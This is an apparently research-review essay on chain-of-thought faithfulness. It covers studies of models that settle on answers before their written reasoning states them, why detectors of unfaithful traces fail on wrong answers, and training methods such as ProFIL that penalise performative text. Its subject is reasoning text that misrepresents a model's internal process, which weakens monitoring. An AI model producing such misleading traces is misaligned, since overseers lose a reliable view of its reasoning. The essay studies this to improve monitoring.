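A model that settles on an answer early isn't misleading if it also writes that answer early. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore compare what the model has settled with what it has written at every step. They count the model as settled when the logit lens, a technique that turns internal activations into next-word probabilities, gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3. A step is aligned if the model has settled and the answer has appeared in the text, or if neither has happened.

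Suppose a model settles on its answer at step 2 of a ten-step trace and first writes it at step 9. Only steps 1, 9 and 10 are aligned, so the trace scores 30%. If the model settles on the answer and writes it at the same step, the trace scores 100%, whether that happens at step 2 or step 9. The average score across nine models and seven benchmarks was 61.9%.

Li and colleagues also calculated how often a model had settled by the midpoint of its trace. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, this rate's correlation with alignment was only 0.048, so early settling barely predicts whether the text reflects what the model has settled on. Both measures come from the same internal probabilities, so the result isn't a direct comparison with forced answers. But it suggests that a forced-answer curve can rise earlier after training without any change in how openly the text states the answer.

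Their most prominent finding is that 58.0% of the mismatches were "confabulated steps", which they interpret as text written after the model had settled on an answer. This figure needs some caution because a misaligned step qualifies if the correct answer's probability hardly changes, even if that probability is low. The category can therefore include steps where the correct answer has already appeared in the text but the model still gives it a low probability.

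An estimated 85% of these steps came from traces in which the model had not settled on its answer two or more steps before writing it. Few of the steps can therefore belong to long stretches of text written after a hidden decision, unless many traces never stated the answer in the expected form. In a sample of 1,704 confabulated steps, the average probability was 0.851 and the model's preferred answer never changed. This sample fits the interpretation well but is under 2% of the total.

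Li and colleagues also found that accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut a trace at a confabulated step than when they cut it at a random one. They take this as evidence that the model didn't need the confabulated steps. But if those steps tend to come late, cutting there also keeps more of the useful reasoning.

The logit lens may measure a model's readiness to write an answer more than its knowledge of it. When one model derived a lower bound of 16 for an expression, the probability of the answer 16 was 0.00. It rose to 1.00 only at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum was therefore 16. The measurement also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own, so a model that has settled on a wrong answer looks as though it hasn't settled.

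### Detection fails where models are wrong

A misleading trace probably does the most harm when the model's answer is wrong, and the tests also work worst in those cases. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* divides 1,303 human-labeled traces by whether their answers are correct. Of the traces labeled unfaithful, 69% have wrong answers. The table shows how well each method separates faithful from unfaithful traces within each group. A score of 0.5 is chance.

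| Method | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic metrics | 0.63–0.67 for the best three | none detectably above chance |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the trace | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Activation probe, Llama-3.1-8B | not significant | 0.67 |
| Activation probe, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.70 | not significant |

Two of the three best metrics work only when their scores are interpreted in the opposite direction from the one intended. One of them removes steps from a trace and treats a larger change in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness. On correct answers, it scored 0.333 in its intended direction. The paper's explanation is that a sound solution can still support its answer without one of its steps, while a justification built around a chosen answer can stop supporting it.

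The probes succeeded on different groups in the two models, and a probe trained on one group didn't work on the other. Small samples may partly explain this, since only 26 of the Llama traces with correct answers were labeled unfaithful. On Llama's wrong answers, the probe's scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with GPT-4o-mini's, and combining the two worked better than GPT-4o-mini alone. The probe and GPT-4o-mini seem to detect different things, so there is reason to use both.

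The audit's researchers also told models to justify a given answer, then trained probes to recognize the resulting traces. The probes worked on these artificial traces but not on the real, human-labeled ones. Probes trained on traces where a hint had changed the answer did transfer to Llama's wrong answers, at least when the hints came from mathematics problems.

All the human labels come from one benchmark, and the annotators may have known which answers were correct. The samples are also too small to rule out that the metrics work modestly well on wrong answers. But the results suggest that if training on cut traces makes a model confidently wrong sooner, the standard metrics may not reveal it.

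### Before and after training

Researchers have run few of these tests on models before and after training on truncated traces. The broader comparisons of training methods cover only ordinary imitation and reinforcement learning.

Han, Lee and Do used RFEval, their test that inserts faulty reasoning, to compare versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. The versions of each model differ mainly in their later training.

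| Version | MiMo-7B, passed (%) | Olmo-3-7B, passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

The drop after the combined training is large, but reinforcement learning alone hardly changed MiMo's score. Han, Lee and Do suggest that rewards for format and correct answers allow models to write incoherent reasoning as long as the answer is right. Part of the drop could also come from the models getting better at resisting bad arguments, which RFEval counts as a failure. The versions also weren't scored on the same questions. A question counted only if the inserted reasoning contradicted the model, which happened on 42% of questions for the Olmo base model and 73% for the final version.

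Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Alignment was 10.6 points lower in the distilled model at 32 billion parameters, though almost all of the drop came from one benchmark. It was 5.6 points higher at 14 billion and barely different at 7 billion. The kinds of mismatch changed much more at 32 billion, a change that a single alignment score would mostly hide. Confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches, while strong disagreements between the internal probability and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

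*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to testing training on cut traces. Its method, ProFIL, forces an answer after every step, finds the first correct answer, and labels all later steps as performative. A probe learns to predict these labels from the original model's activations and then stays fixed. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original model processes each new trace so that the probe can score it. If the average score is too high, the trace receives no reward and an advantage of zero, even if its answer is right.

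They compared this with ordinary GRPO from the same starting models. On a set of programming problems, the probe flagged 26.7% of traces after ordinary training and 7.6% after ProFIL. The paper reports reductions of 11–100% across four sets of tasks, but the 100% reduction is a fall from three flagged traces to none out of 500. The 11% reduction, on tool-use tasks, is small enough to be due to chance.

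Because training used the same probe, Parekh and Goyal also ran independent checks. A new probe trained on the updated model found a similar drop on the programming problems, from 29.0% to 6.9%. GPT-4.1, which saw only the text, judged 49% of the ordinary traces faithful and 73% of those from ProFIL. A second judge compared traces in pairs and found the ordinary one more padded in 57% of cases, a much smaller difference. The original probe scored a perfect 1.000 against new forced-answer labels throughout training, which is surprisingly high because it had scored 0.928 on held-out data before training.

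These checks make it fairly likely that ProFIL removed repetitive text. For example, many ordinary traces but no ProFIL traces restarted a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation". But the labels mark every step after the first correct forced answer as performative, so the method can also discourage useful checking. Final accuracy on the programming problems fell from 21.4% to 18.3%, a difference of only four problems, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.8% to 83.0%. Each kind of training was run only once.

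Penalizing length alone shortened the programming traces but increased the flagged share to 37.4%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Shorter traces after S-GRPO or self-distillation are therefore not good evidence that those methods removed performative reasoning.

ProFIL's tests also don't check whether a reader can identify the model's answer as soon as a probe can, which is the central comparison in *Reasoning Theater*. They do measure how much text follows the first correct forced answer. The published evaluations of S-GRPO, anytime training, meta reinforcement fine-tuning and truncated-reasoning self-distillation don't appear to compare a probe, forced answers and a monitor before and after training, and neither do Gai and colleagues' audit of written steps or RLCM's calibration tests.

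Such a comparison could not rely on forced answers alone, because training can improve them without making the model settle earlier. Researchers would also have to train a new probe for each version of the model, since a change in activations alone could make an old one fail. If training shortens the traces, they should compare positions by token count as well as by percentage. If the new probe then found the answer earlier but the monitor did not, the text would have become a worse guide to what the model had settled.
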